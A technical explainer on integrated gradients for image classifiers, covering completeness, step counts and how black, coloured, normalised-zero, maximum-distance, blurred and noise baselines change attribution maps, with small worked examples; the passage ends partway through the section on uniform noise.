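# Choosing a baseline for integrated gradients on images, and averaging over many with expected gradients

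## What is a baseline, and why does integrated gradients need one?

Integrated gradients is a method for explaining a neural network's output by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) presented it in the form that people still use in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, and tried it on photographs, retinal scans, text and molecules. For an image, every pixel gets a score, and plotting the scores at the pixels' positions gives an attribution map.

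Integrated gradients takes two images, the picture to explain and a baseline, which is a comparison image that the user must supply. Most users supply a plain black one. A different baseline generally gives a different attribution map, even when the network and the picture stay the same, so readers need to know how the baseline enters the calculation to interpret the map properly.

### Scores and gradients

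An image classifier is a network that takes a picture and gives a score to each class of object it was trained to tell apart. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels enters the network as 150,528 numbers, the red, green and blue intensities at each pixel. The scores are either raw values, called logits, or the result of a final step, the softmax, which converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to one. F(x) denotes one of these scores for the picture x, such as the score for "goldfinch".

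The gradient of F gives, for each input number, how fast the score would change if that number increased slightly while all the others stayed fixed. Training a network already requires gradients, so the software to compute them is available, and an obvious way to explain a classification is to draw the gradient as an image and look for the bright pixels. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, describe such maps as visually noisy and call their correspondence to the regions a person would pick out "rough at best".

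A noisy gradient map isn't necessarily wrong, since the network might really depend on scattered pixels. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan tested this possibility in *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), a year before their integrated gradients paper. They used a photograph that the image classifier GoogleNet (also known as Inception) labelled "reflex camera" with a softmax score of 0.9938. Most of the high-gradient pixels lay to the left of the camera or above it. When they blacked out those regions, the score rose slightly to 0.9966, so the high-gradient pixels there were irrelevant to the classification.

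### Saturation

The reason is easiest to see in a network with one input and one unit, an example from the 2017 paper:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

Here ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and zero otherwise. The function rises from 0 to 1 with a slope of 1 between x = 0 and x = 1, and is flat beyond x = 1. Suppose we want to explain the output at x = 2. The output is 1 there and 0 at x = 0, and only x could have caused the difference. But the gradient at x = 2 is zero, so a gradient map gives x no credit. This problem is called saturation, which means the output has stopped responding to a feature that produced it.

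Sundararajan, Taly and Yan turned the complaint into a requirement called sensitivity. If an input and a baseline differ in one feature and their outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero score. We can say that x = 2 "made a difference" only by comparing its output with what the output would otherwise have been, which the example implicitly takes to be the output at x = 0.

Large networks saturate as well. In 2016, Sundararajan and colleagues took thirty random photographs from ImageNet, the large labelled collection used to train the network, and multiplied all the pixel intensities by a factor α that ran from 0 (a black image) to 1 (the full photograph). The score of the winning class rose and then went flat in every case, for most images by about α = 0.2. The softmax is not the only cause, because the logits flattened too. Nearly all of the rise in the score happens at low α, but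 the gradient at the full photograph is measured where the score is flat.

### The formula

Integrated gradients deals with saturation by looking at the whole range. Let x be the image, x′ the baseline, and α a number between 0 and 1. The image x′ + α(x − x′) is a blend of the two, equal to the baseline at α = 0 and to the picture at α = 1. With a black baseline the blends are simply the picture at increasing brightness. The score for pixel i is

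IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The first factor, xᵢ − x′ᵢ, is how far the pixel has moved from its value in the baseline. The fraction inside the integral is the gradient of the score with respect to pixel i, taken at the blended image instead of at the finished one. The integral from 0 to 1 averages that gradient over all the blends. So a pixel's score is its change from the baseline times the average gradient along the straight line from baseline to image. (For a colour image, "pixel" here means one colour channel of one pixel.)

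In the saturated example, with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half. The average slope is 0.5 and the input changes by 2, so the score is 0.5 × 2 = 1. This equals the rise in output, whereas the gradient at x = 2 is 0.

That agreement is general, and its name is completeness: the scores of all the pixels add up to the output for the image minus the output for the baseline. The derivation is short. Define g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)), the network's output as a function of the blend alone. Then g(0) = F(x′) and g(1) = F(x), and the fundamental theorem of calculus gives

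F(x) − F(x′) = ∫₀¹ g′(α) dα

As α increases, pixel i changes at the constant rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ. By the chain rule, g′(α) is the sum over all pixels of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ, with the gradient taken at the blended image. If we substitute this sum into the integral and integrate term by term, each term is IGᵢ from the formula above.

Networks built from ReLUs have kinks where no gradient exists. The 2017 paper requires only that F be continuous, and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that this is too weak. Cantor's staircase is continuous and has slope zero almost everywhere, yet it climbs from 0 to 1, so integrating its slope gives 0 where the true change is 1. They instead require F to be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that there is a fixed limit on how steeply it can change, and differentiable at almost every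 point of the line being integrated along. Common networks are Lipschitz continuous. The second condition can fail, for instance for max(x, y) along the line x = y, but the correction doesn't change how the method is used in practice.

The derivation holds for any baseline x′, so the scores add up exactly whether the baseline is a black image or a photograph, although the total changes with the baseline. Completeness therefore gives no reason to prefer one baseline over another. It also fixes only the total, not how that total is divided among the pixels. Lerma and Lucas show this with the product x₁x₂ and a curved path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The score of x₁ is the area under the curve and the score of x₂ is the area above it, so the two add up to 1 for any such curve. The straight line gives each variable half. In 2017 Sundararajan, Taly and Yan argued that the straight line is the only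 path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Lerma and Lucas found contrived exceptions but saw no reason to give up the straight line.

Completeness is also useful beyond pixel maps. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) split each pixel's score among the separate routes a signal can take through the network's layers. The pieces still add up to the output difference from the baseline.

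### Computing the scores

Nobody can solve the integral by hand for a real network, so software approximates it with a sum. It picks m evenly spaced blends, computes the gradient at each, averages the gradients and multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. Sundararajan and colleagues report in their 2017 paper that 20 to 300 steps are enough to come within 5% of the integral, although a translation network they tried needed 100 to 1000. They recommend comparing the sum of the scores with F(x) − F(x′), which takes almost no extra computation, and raising m if the two disagree.

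The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) illustrates the check. With 20 steps from 0 to 2, and the slope at the kink counted as zero, nine of the twenty gradients equal 1, so the score is 0.9 instead of 1. Forty steps give 0.95, and 300 give 0.993. A large gap proves that the sum is too coarse, but a small gap does not prove that every pixel's score is right, because the check uses only the total, where an overestimate for one pixel can cancel an underestimate for another.

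Current practice has changed little. The *Integrated Gradients* documentation page for Captum, a widely used library for explaining networks, gives a default of 50 steps and an option to return the completeness gap with the scores. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026), which explains vision networks through concepts, uses an all-black baseline and between 50 and 300 steps.

### Drawing the map

A colour photograph gives three scores per pixel, but a map can show only one brightness per pixel. The usual method adds the three scores, takes the absolute value of the sum, and caps the results at the 99th percentile, so the top one per cent of pixels all appear white. Smilkov and colleagues explain that a few pixels have values far above the rest, and that without the cap a map may be almost entirely black.

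They take the absolute value because the sign often depends on the surroundings. For the class "ball", a dark ball on a bright background gives negative gradients, while a white ball on a dark background gives positive ones. They found that dropping the sign made clearer pictures for ImageNet photographs. They would keep it for handwritten digits, where it is informative because the digits are always white on black.

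After these steps, a pixel that lowered the score looks just like one that raised it, and the brightness values no longer sum to the difference between the network's scores for the image and the baseline. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" (2017) keeps the signs when it applies integrated gradients to a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina, showing positive scores in green and negative ones in red. The edges of the lesions were positive and their interiors negative, so the paper concludes that the network was responding to the boundary of a lesion. Absolute values would have hidden this difference by making both the edges and the interiors bright.

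### A model with two pixels

Real maps are too big to check by hand, so it helps to have a tiny model in which every number is visible. Take an image of two pixels, x₁ and x₂, with intensities from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and a "network" that multiplies them:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ × x₂

The score is high only when both pixels are bright. The image to explain is (1, 0.5), a white pixel next to a mid-grey one, and its score is 0.5.

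Let the baseline be any pair (a, b). The gradient with respect to x₁ is just the value of the other pixel, which moves steadily from b to x₂ along the line, so its average is (x₂ + b)/2. The first pixel has changed by x₁ − a. The same reasoning with the pixels swapped gives the second score:

score of pixel 1 = (x₁ − a)(x₂ + b)/2

score of pixel 2 = (x₂ − b)(x₁ + a)/2

The two scores add up to x₁x₂ − ab, the output for the image minus the output for the baseline, as completeness requires. With a black baseline, (0, 0), the scores are 1 × 0.25 = 0.25 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each pixel gets half of the output of 0.5, although one is twice as bright as the other. That seems reasonable for a product, which is zero if either pixel is zero.

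The plain gradient at the picture is 0.5 for the white pixel and 1 for the grey one, which makes the dimmer pixel look twice as important. Another common shortcut is to multiply each gradient by the pixel's value. This gives both pixels 0.5, but the total is 1, double the output it is meant to explain.

Because the gradient changes at a constant rate here, its average along the line equals its value at the midpoint, so a single evaluation gives the exact scores. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, extend the idea to networks that process graphs by building the network entirely from polynomials, so that a known, finite number of evaluations gives the integral exactly. Ordinary image classifiers are not polynomials, so we still have to choose m for them.

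### Why a baseline, and why black

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan justify the baseline by the way people assign blame. When people blame something for an outcome, they compare what happened with what would have happened without it. This comparison is awkward for an image classifier, which needs a number for every pixel and has no way to mark a pixel as absent. Integrated gradients therefore uses a single image, the baseline, to represent absence, or missingness.

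The 2017 paper gives two conditions for the baseline image. One is that the network's score for the class in question should be close to zero at the baseline. If F(x′) is about zero, the pixel scores add up to about F(x), so a reader can treat them as a division of the output among the pixels without considering the baseline. If the picture scored 0.99 and the baseline 0.30, the map would account only for the 0.69 difference. A black image scores near zero on the GoogleNet classifier.

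This condition is easy to meet, though. A clear photograph of a microscope will normally score near zero for "elephant". The paper also describes a worse case, an adversarial example made by altering the microscope picture by a tiny, carefully computed amount, invisible to a person, so that its elephant score is zero. If this picture were the baseline, the map would contain traces of the alteration as well as features of the elephant. The baseline must therefore also carry no signal, so that whatever appears in the map belongs to the input.

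Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) argue that a black image is a suitable baseline because it shows no objects and people would also call it an absence of signal. They note that an image of random noise has the same property, but they prefer black because it may give cleaner pictures of edges. This reason concerns how the attribution map looks. Both of their image experiments use black, so the paper contains no evidence that noise would have been a worse choice.

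*The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (Cui and Fan, 2026) is a more recent defence of the black baseline that does not require the network's output there to be near zero. It compares the baseline to the stationary road against which a car's speed is measured. Without the road the measurement means nothing, yet people rarely state it. Cui and Fan take the unstated reference for images to be a pixel value of zero. But when they gave a black image to DETR, an object-detection network, it still produced boxes and class scores. They therefore fix the input at black and treat whatever the network outputs there as the zero point. This is consistent because completeness still holds, but the attributions then explain how the output differs from the output on a black image, and can no longer be read as explaining the output alone.

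People often use a zero baseline without choosing it. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, sum up the role of the baseline in the question "Compared to what?" and note that many implementations use all zeros. Captum fills in zero when the user gives no baseline. Many image pipelines subtract an average colour before the picture reaches the network, and in those an input of zeros is a dull grey, not black.

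On 10 January 2020, the online journal *Distill* published *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* by Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, which examines how the choice of baseline affects image maps. Several earlier papers, including the 2017 one, had already discussed how to represent a missing pixel. The article uses Inception V4, a later relative of GoogleNet that picks the right one of ImageNet's 1000 classes for over 80% of the validation images. It shows four of these images, all of which the network classified correctly and with high confidence. It computes the scores with 500 steps and draws the maps in the usual way, by summing, taking absolute values and capping.

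Even after the numerical approximation had converged, the maps from a black baseline looked odd. The map for "goldfinch" highlighted the green background, and the map for "killer whale" left out the black parts of the whale, where the difference from the baseline is zero. "Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines" examines whether the method is sensitive to the choice of baseline, why a black image should be the natural choice, and what the alternatives are. It then redraws the four maps using other colours, blurred and random images, and averages over many baselines.

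## Why does a black baseline hide black pixels, and does another colour help?

The black parts of the killer whale are missing from its attribution map because integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the pixel's difference from the baseline. A black pixel doesn't differ from a black baseline, so its score is exactly zero, however much the network depends on it.

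A black baseline also shrinks the scores of nearly black pixels in proportion to their intensity. A pixel with intensity 0.05 needs twenty times the average gradient of a white pixel to get the same score. Bright colours are affected too, because the formula treats the three colour channels separately. A pure red pixel has zero green and zero blue, so only its red channel can get a nonzero score, even if the network recognises the colour by its lack of green.

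The effect is easy to see in photographs of dark objects. Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019), in *XRAI*, show an example where a black baseline gives no credit to the centre of a black beetle but does give credit to bright pixels in the background. Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, found that the maps for DenseNet121, another ImageNet classifier, mostly missed objects made of dark pixels.

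The background lights up partly because completeness fixes the total, so credit that cannot go to a black pixel has to go somewhere else. Take a two-pixel network whose output is high when the first pixel is bright and the second is dark:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ × (1 − x₂)

The image (1, 0), a white pixel next to a black one, has output 1, and an all-black baseline, (0, 0), has output 0. Only the first pixel differs between the two, so it gets the whole score of 1. The black pixel gets 0, even though turning it white would take the output from 1 to 0. A white baseline, (1, 1), also has output 0, but it differs from the image only in the second pixel, so the black pixel gets the whole score of 1. Both maps satisfy completeness, although they credit different pixels.

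### Changing the colour

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* includes an interactive figure in which the reader picks a colour from a picture and sees the map for a baseline of that colour. Whatever the colour, pixels that match it disappear from the map, even when they are part of the main object. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) argue in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* that choosing any constant baseline amounts to deciding in advance that a particular pixel value is unimportant.

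The two-pixel model from the previous section, f = x₁ × x₂, outputs 0.5 for the image (1, 0.5), a white pixel next to a mid-grey one.

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Score of the white pixel | Score of the grey pixel | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Mid-grey (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| White (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Each sum equals 0.5 minus the output at the baseline, as completeness requires. If we drew the scores as maps of absolute values, as is usual, the grey baseline would highlight only the white pixel and the white baseline would highlight only the grey one. Both pixels matter, though, because blacking out either one makes the output zero.

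The grey pixel's score changes sign with the baseline, although brightening the pixel always raises the output. The gradient with respect to that pixel is the value of the other pixel, which is never negative and averages 0.5 on the line from black, 0.75 on the line from grey and 1 on the line from white. The sign changes because the pixel brightens by 0.5 on the line from black, which raises the output, and darkens by 0.5 on the line from white, which lowers it. The score of −0.5 therefore means that the output is lower than it would be if this pixel were white, not that the pixel is evidence against the class. Readers of a signed map, such as the green and red maps of the retina in the 2017 paper, need to know the baseline to interpret a negative score.

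*Captum A Unified And Generic Model Interpretability Library For PyTorch* lists black images, white images and the average of the two as common baselines, and leaves the choice to the user. Each is a single colour, so it hides pixels of that colour. Kapishnikov and colleagues use a black and a white baseline together, which brought both the dark and the bright pixels of the beetle into the map. Averaging over many baselines extends this idea.

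### Does a black pixel deserve a zero?

Sundararajan and Taly, who co-invented integrated gradients, explain in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that the method is mathematically guaranteed to give a score of zero to any pixel with the same value in the picture and the baseline. The defence of this property is that the baseline represents absence, so a pixel that matches it is absent from the picture and should get no credit for the output. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee draw attention to the problem in their *Distill* article, but agree that this property is central to the definition of a baseline.

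The argument works well for MNIST, a standard collection of small handwritten digits in white on black. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black background. If a map is meant to show which strokes made the network answer "8", the background should get no attribution.

Even so, the zeros can mislead people who study the maps. Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a digit classifier's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and found that the maps from integrated gradients hardly changed. That would be a serious flaw, because an explanation of a trained network should depend on its training. But they had taken the absolute values of the scores and then measured similarity by rank correlation, which compares the order of the scores in two maps. In their note, written in reply, Sundararajan and Taly showed that two lists of random positive numbers have a rank correlation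 above 0.8 if half their entries are zero in the same places. With a black baseline, most of a digit's map is zero in the same places for every network.

They then compared only the pixels that differ from the baseline, using 50 digits. The correlation dropped sharply once the output layer was random, but it levelled off at around 0.4. The remaining similarity also comes from the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ. When the gradients are random, each score is the pixel's brightness times a random number, so a faint copy of the picture appears on the map whatever the network has learned. Pairs of maps made this way had an average correlation of 0.424. With the signs kept, the correlation between the trained and randomised networks fell to zero.

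The defence is weaker where black is the object's own colour, as on the killer whale's flank, and doesn't mean that something is missing. The documentation for Alibi, another library for explaining networks, gives the example of a classifier that decides whether a photograph was taken at night or during the day. Dark pixels are probably the best evidence of night, but a black baseline gives the black ones zero attribution. The same problem occurs in MNIST. A 3 differs from an 8 by the strokes it lacks on the left, where the pixels are black, so a black baseline gives the gap no attribution.

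*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* illustrates the problem with a thought experiment from medicine. Suppose a network predicts medical risk and has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If we explain its prediction for a patient with a blood sugar level of 0 using the common baseline of all zeros, blood sugar gets no credit, although a level of 0 would be fatal. The formula subtracts the baseline from the input and gets 0, even though the patient's 0 is a measurement and the baseline's 0 was supposed to mean "no information". Sarpong and Commey call the zero baseline "often pathological" for this reason, and note that it mixes up "important to the model" with "not equal to zero".

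### When zero means grey

For most pretrained image networks, an input of zeros is grey, not black. The developers of PyTorch, a widely used framework for building networks, state that their pretrained classifiers expect normalised inputs. The user scales the pixel values to lie between 0 and 1, subtracts an average for each channel (0.485 for red, 0.456 for green, 0.406 for blue), and divides by a standard deviation (0.229, 0.224 and 0.225). A black pixel therefore becomes (0 − 0.485)/0.229, or about −2.1, in the red channel, −2.0 in the green and −1.8 in the blue. A white pixel's values are between 2.2 and 2.6. An input of zeros is the average colour, a slightly warm grey.

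If someone normalises a picture and then uses zeros as the baseline, the map hides mid-tones. The whale's black flank is about two units from the baseline and can score again, while grey rock or water near the average colour can't. The user may believe that the map still hides black pixels and shows mid-tones.

This is easy to do by accident, because Captum's default baseline is zero regardless of how the user prepared the picture. Captum's tutorial *Model Interpretation for Pretrained Deep Learning Models* describes the path as running "from the black image to our input image", but its code normalises the photograph and passes no baseline, so the path actually starts at grey. Later, when the code covers parts of the photograph with the value 0, the tutorial correctly calls the result a grey patch.

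Captum's tutorial *Showcases integrated gradients on CIFAR10 dataset* uses much smaller images and normalises each channel with a mean and standard deviation of 0.5. Its baseline is the input multiplied by zero, which is exactly mid-grey under this normalisation, while black is −1. PyTorch's *Model Understanding with Captum* (2021) also uses the default all-zeros baseline, although a comment in the code warns that it "may differ depending on your data".

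The remedy is to choose the baseline as an image and preprocess it the same way as the photograph. A black baseline then has the values −2.1, −2.0 and −1.8 in the three channels. Normalisation no longer affects the scores, because dividing by the standard deviation scales xᵢ − x′ᵢ by some factor and the gradient by its inverse, so their product stays the same.

The distinction can also matter when interpreting or repeating published comparisons. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports a test of integrated gradients on 500 ImageNet photographs using DiffID, a score based on adding and removing the highest-ranked pixels, where higher is better. A baseline labelled "zero" scored 0.156 and one labelled "mean" scored 0.272. If the zeros were inserted after ImageNet normalisation, "zero" would already be the average ImageNet colour. The two baselines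 can differ only if the zeros were inserted before normalisation or "mean" refers to something else, such as the average of each photograph.

### Shifting the inputs

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues had already studied a controlled version of this problem in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017). They trained a network on MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 for the page to 1 for the ink. Then they subtracted 1 from every pixel, giving values from −1 to 0, and built a second network for the shifted digits.

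The second network differs from the first only in the biases of its first layer, the constants that each unit adds to its weighted sum of inputs. A unit computes w·x + b. If every input shifts by m, the weighted sum changes by w·m, and replacing b with b − w·m cancels the change exactly. So the two networks give the same output and the same gradient for every digit, and both classify 98.3% of them correctly. Kindermans and colleagues argue that a reliable method should also produce the same map for both, a requirement they call input invariance.

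Integrated gradients met this requirement with a black baseline, defined as the smallest pixel value in the dataset. That value is 0 for the first network and −1 for the second, so each pixel is the same distance from the baseline in both. Integrated gradients failed the requirement with a baseline of zero, because zero is the value of the ink in the shifted digits. The strokes therefore get no credit, and only the rest of the image can get any.

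They also tried shifts that vary from pixel to pixel. When they added an image of a checkered box to every digit, again adjusting the biases to cancel it, the checks appeared in the maps even with the black baseline. When the shift was a hand-drawn cat, with values limited to between −0.3 and 0.3 so that the digit stayed visible, the map for a digit showed a cat.

I don't think the cat shows a defect in the formula, because each of these failures comes from shifting the image without shifting the baseline. If the baseline gets the same shift, the difference is (x + m) − (x′ + m) = x − x′, the gradients along the line are the same, and the maps agree for any m, including the cat. The network with the cat built into its biases responds to the cat drawing as the original network responds to a black image, so a uniform dark image is not an equivalent baseline for it.

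Kindermans and colleagues accept that normalising the data to undo the shift would have fixed many of the methods. They worry about users who don't know what happened to the data before it reached the network. A cat in the explanation of a digit is easy to spot, but a similar distortion in an audio or language network could easily be missed.

### A recent argument for black

Cui and Fan recommend a black baseline, though they know that the choice is still open. They reject the 2017 advice to look for a baseline with an output near zero. In their view, that advice seems to work for classifiers mainly because the softmax squeezes the scores of unlikely classes towards zero. An object detector also outputs the coordinates of the boxes it places around objects, and these don't pass through a softmax. Their example is the set of boxes that DETR returned for a black image, described in the previous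 section. Working backwards from a desired output to an input that produces it is nearly impossible, so the input has to be chosen first. They choose black because they hold that people and networks both interpret a pixel's value relative to zero.

The DETR result is good evidence against the near-zero rule, at least for detectors, but it gives no reason to prefer black to white or grey. If anything, it weakens the older idea that a black image represents absence to a network, since DETR returned objects for one. The result doesn't show how classifiers respond to blank images.

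The claim about zero is harder to defend, because what zero stands for depends on how the images are encoded. Kindermans and colleagues' two networks for classifying digits compute the same outputs, but zero is the background in one and the digit in the other. After the usual ImageNet preprocessing, zero stands for grey. Cui and Fan treat a completely black image and an all-zero input as the same thing, which is only true before preprocessing. Black has some claim to be the natural reference for people, because it is what we see without light, but we also treat black as a feature, as when we describe a killer whale as black.

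Their comparison with a car's speed has a similar limit. Speed must be measured relative to something, but measuring it relative to the car in front isn't a mistake. Cui and Fan acknowledge this when they write that "the baseline can be chosen arbitrarily" as long as the user explains the difference from it.

Their experiments don't test the colour either, because every baseline was all zeros. They ran their method on 1,194 photographs from COCO, an object-detection dataset, and measured the gap between the sum of the scores and the change in output, which is the completeness check from the previous section. For class probabilities, the average gap was 0.029 when they used features from late in the network, against 0.98 for ODAM, an earlier method that uses a single gradient. Any baseline can pass this check with enough steps.

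Their version of the method should still reduce the blind spot. They score features inside the network instead of pixels, and their baseline is the features that a black image produces at the same layer. Each feature depends on a neighbourhood of pixels, so a feature on the whale's flank, close to a white patch, will usually differ from the corresponding feature of a black image and can get credit. Its score is guaranteed to be zero only if the whole neighbourhood is black. The resulting map is coarser, because one feature covers many pixels.

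## What do blurred, random-noise and maximum-distance baselines change in the map?

A single-colour baseline gives no attribution to pixels of that colour, so a natural next step is a baseline that varies from pixel to pixel. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee describe four: an image with each pixel as far as possible from its original value, a blurred copy of the original, random noise, and the original with random noise added. None of the four leaves out the same colour in every image, but each has its own defect.

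### Maximum distance

The maximum-distance baseline is the valid image whose pixel values have the largest total absolute difference from the input's. Each value contributes to that total separately, so we find the baseline by moving each one to the farther end of its range. With intensities from 0 to 1, anything above 0.5 becomes 0 and anything below 0.5 becomes 1. The difference xᵢ − x′ᵢ is then at least 0.5 in magnitude. The killer whale's black flank becomes white in the baseline and gets the largest possible difference, so its colour no longer makes its score zero.

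The maximum-distance baseline represents missing information poorly because it looks like a harsh photographic negative of the picture, with the outlines intact. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee concede that it contains a lot of information about the picture, so the map no longer explains the output relative to a lack of information. Tan (2022) makes the same objection in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, pointing to the visible object outlines, and argues that a baseline should not depend on the picture.

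For a picture made only of pure black and pure white pixels, the maximum-distance baseline is the picture's negative. Halfway along the line from the negative to the picture, every pixel has the value 0.5, so the blend is a flat grey. The second half of the line is the path from a grey baseline to the picture, and the first half is the path from the same baseline to the negative, in reverse. Each pixel's score is therefore its score for the picture against a grey baseline, minus its score for the negative against that baseline. If the network recognises the object equally well in the negative, perhaps because it relies on outlines, the scores add up to zero, however confident the classification is.

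The maximum-distance baseline also jumps between black and white at mid-grey. In the earlier two-pixel model f = x₁ × x₂, the image (1, 0.51) has the baseline (0, 0), and both pixels score 0.255. The image (1, 0.49) looks the same to a person, but its baseline is (0, 1), so the white pixel scores 0.745 and the grey one −0.255. A shadow or a smooth sky that crosses mid-grey can get a visible seam in its map from this jump alone.

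### Blur

The blurred baseline comes from work on a slightly different problem. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, looked for the smallest region of a photograph whose deletion makes a classifier's score drop sharply. They tried deleting a region by replacing it with a constant colour, random noise or a blurred copy of itself. They wanted a change that could plausibly happen to a photograph.

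An optimiser chose which region to delete, balancing a small deleted area against a low remaining score. It often found patterns that confuse the network instead of removing the object. With a constant fill, it drew sharp, unnatural shapes in the sky and left the pole it should have deleted. When it had to lower the score under constant, noise and blur fills at once, it added swirls along the rim of a cup. Fong and Vedaldi explain that constant colours and noise create sharp contrasts more easily than blur does, and that these contrasts trigger such artefacts. They used blur for most of their results and also forced the deleted regions to be smooth. To test the regions they had found, they deleted them from 5,000 ImageNet photographs with each fill. GoogleNet's score fell quickly with all three, which suggests that the regions mattered and not just the blur.

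Blurring an object can remove more information for a network than for a person. In one example, the network gave a photograph of a person playing a flute a score of 0.9973 for "flute". *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, notes that when the flute is blurred, the network's score drops, but a person can still guess what the object is from the rest of the scene.

Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee took up the idea by blurring the whole picture and using the result as the baseline, because it matches people's intuition about missing information. "Missing" now means that the detail is gone but the rough colour of each neighbourhood remains. But the difference between the picture and this baseline, which multiplies each average gradient, is precisely the detail that the blur removed. Consider a row of six pixels with an edge in the middle, blurred by replacing each pixel with the average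 of itself and its two neighbours (repeating the end values beyond the row):

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blurred baseline | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Difference | 0 | 0 | −1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the model adds up the six pixels. Every gradient is 1, so the scores equal the differences between the image and the blurred baseline. Only the two pixels at the edge have nonzero scores, although the model weights all six equally. The scores add up to zero because the blur moves brightness across the edge but leaves the total at 3. A black baseline would give scores of 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1.

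A real network is not linear, and its average gradients differ from pixel to pixel, but a pixel that equals its baseline value still scores zero. So the inside of any flat area wider than the blur comes out blank or nearly blank. A uniformly black stretch of the whale's flank can vanish again, this time because its pixels match their neighbours. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee describe this as a bias towards high-frequency information, meaning fine detail and edges.

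A wider blur extends the problem by spreading credit further from the edge. If we average over five pixels instead of three, the differences become 0, −1/5, −2/5, 2/5, 1/5, 0. A very wide blur turns the picture into a single average colour, and the blind spot for that colour returns. A very narrow one leaves the object recognisable, so the output at the baseline is close to the output for the picture and, by completeness, the attributions sum to a small number. Fong and Vedaldi used a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 10 pixels for GoogleNet, on pictures 224 pixels wide. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, used 20 pixels on medical images 512 pixels wide, about the same proportion. I know of no principled rule for choosing the width, and Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee describe their own choices as "somewhat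 arbitrary".

People also disagree about whether a blurred image is off-distribution, meaning so unlike the training images that the network's output on it may mean little. Sarpong and Commey draw the path from a blurred baseline as staying among the training data, and the path from a zero baseline as starting outside it. Geiger and colleagues group blurred images with black and noisy ones, far from the data. The first claim rests on a schematic drawing with two features, and the second is an argument about medical scans, so neither settles the question for photographs. The answer probably depends on the width of the blur, because slightly soft photographs are common, but classifiers aren't normally trained on photographs so blurred that nobody could name the object.

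### Blurring as a path

Even with a blurred baseline, the blends along the straight line look odd. The halfway blend is the blurred picture with all the fine detail added at half strength. In *Attribution in Scale and Space*, Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020) propose sharpening the picture gradually instead, so that coarse shapes appear before fine texture. Their method, Blur Integrated Gradients, sums the gradients along this curved path, each multiplied by how fast the pixel is changing at that step. The proposal also revises Sundararajan's 2017 advice to use a black baseline.

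The argument for blurring is that the path from the picture to the baseline should only destroy information. If the path creates a new feature, the output may change because the network detects that feature. The argument uses a condition from scale-space theory, the mathematics of viewing an image at different levels of detail: as the blur increases, no bright spot may get brighter and no dark spot darker. Together with three requirements of symmetry and consistency, this condition leaves Gaussian blur as the only option among methods that average over neighbouring pixels. Fading to black creates no new spots but can darken an existing dark one, while fading to noise creates new spots.

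In one example from Xu and colleagues, a network correctly classified a container as "eggnog". Integrated gradients with a noise baseline attributed the prediction to the top of the container, while the blur path attributed it to the packaging label. When Xu and colleagues tested containers of similar shape and colour without the label, the network classified them as "water jug", so the label seems to have been decisive. In a photograph of a baboon, a black baseline emphasised the light parts, and a greyscale copy of the photograph, used as a baseline, emphasised the pink face and bottom. The blur path emphasised the shape of the head and limbs. Xu and colleagues describe the blur path as biased towards shape and ordinary integrated gradients as biased towards colour.

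Users of Xu and colleagues' method still have to choose a maximum blur, large enough that nothing informative remains, so the claim that it needs no baseline is only partly true.

### Uniform noise

In a uniform-noise baseline, each channel of each pixel is a separate random draw that doesn't depend on the image, with all values in the valid range equally likely. The result looks like television static. This treats a missing pixel as one that could have had any value, whatever its neighbours are. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee suggest it as a way to avoid the edge bias of blur, and it doesn't favour any chosen colour either.

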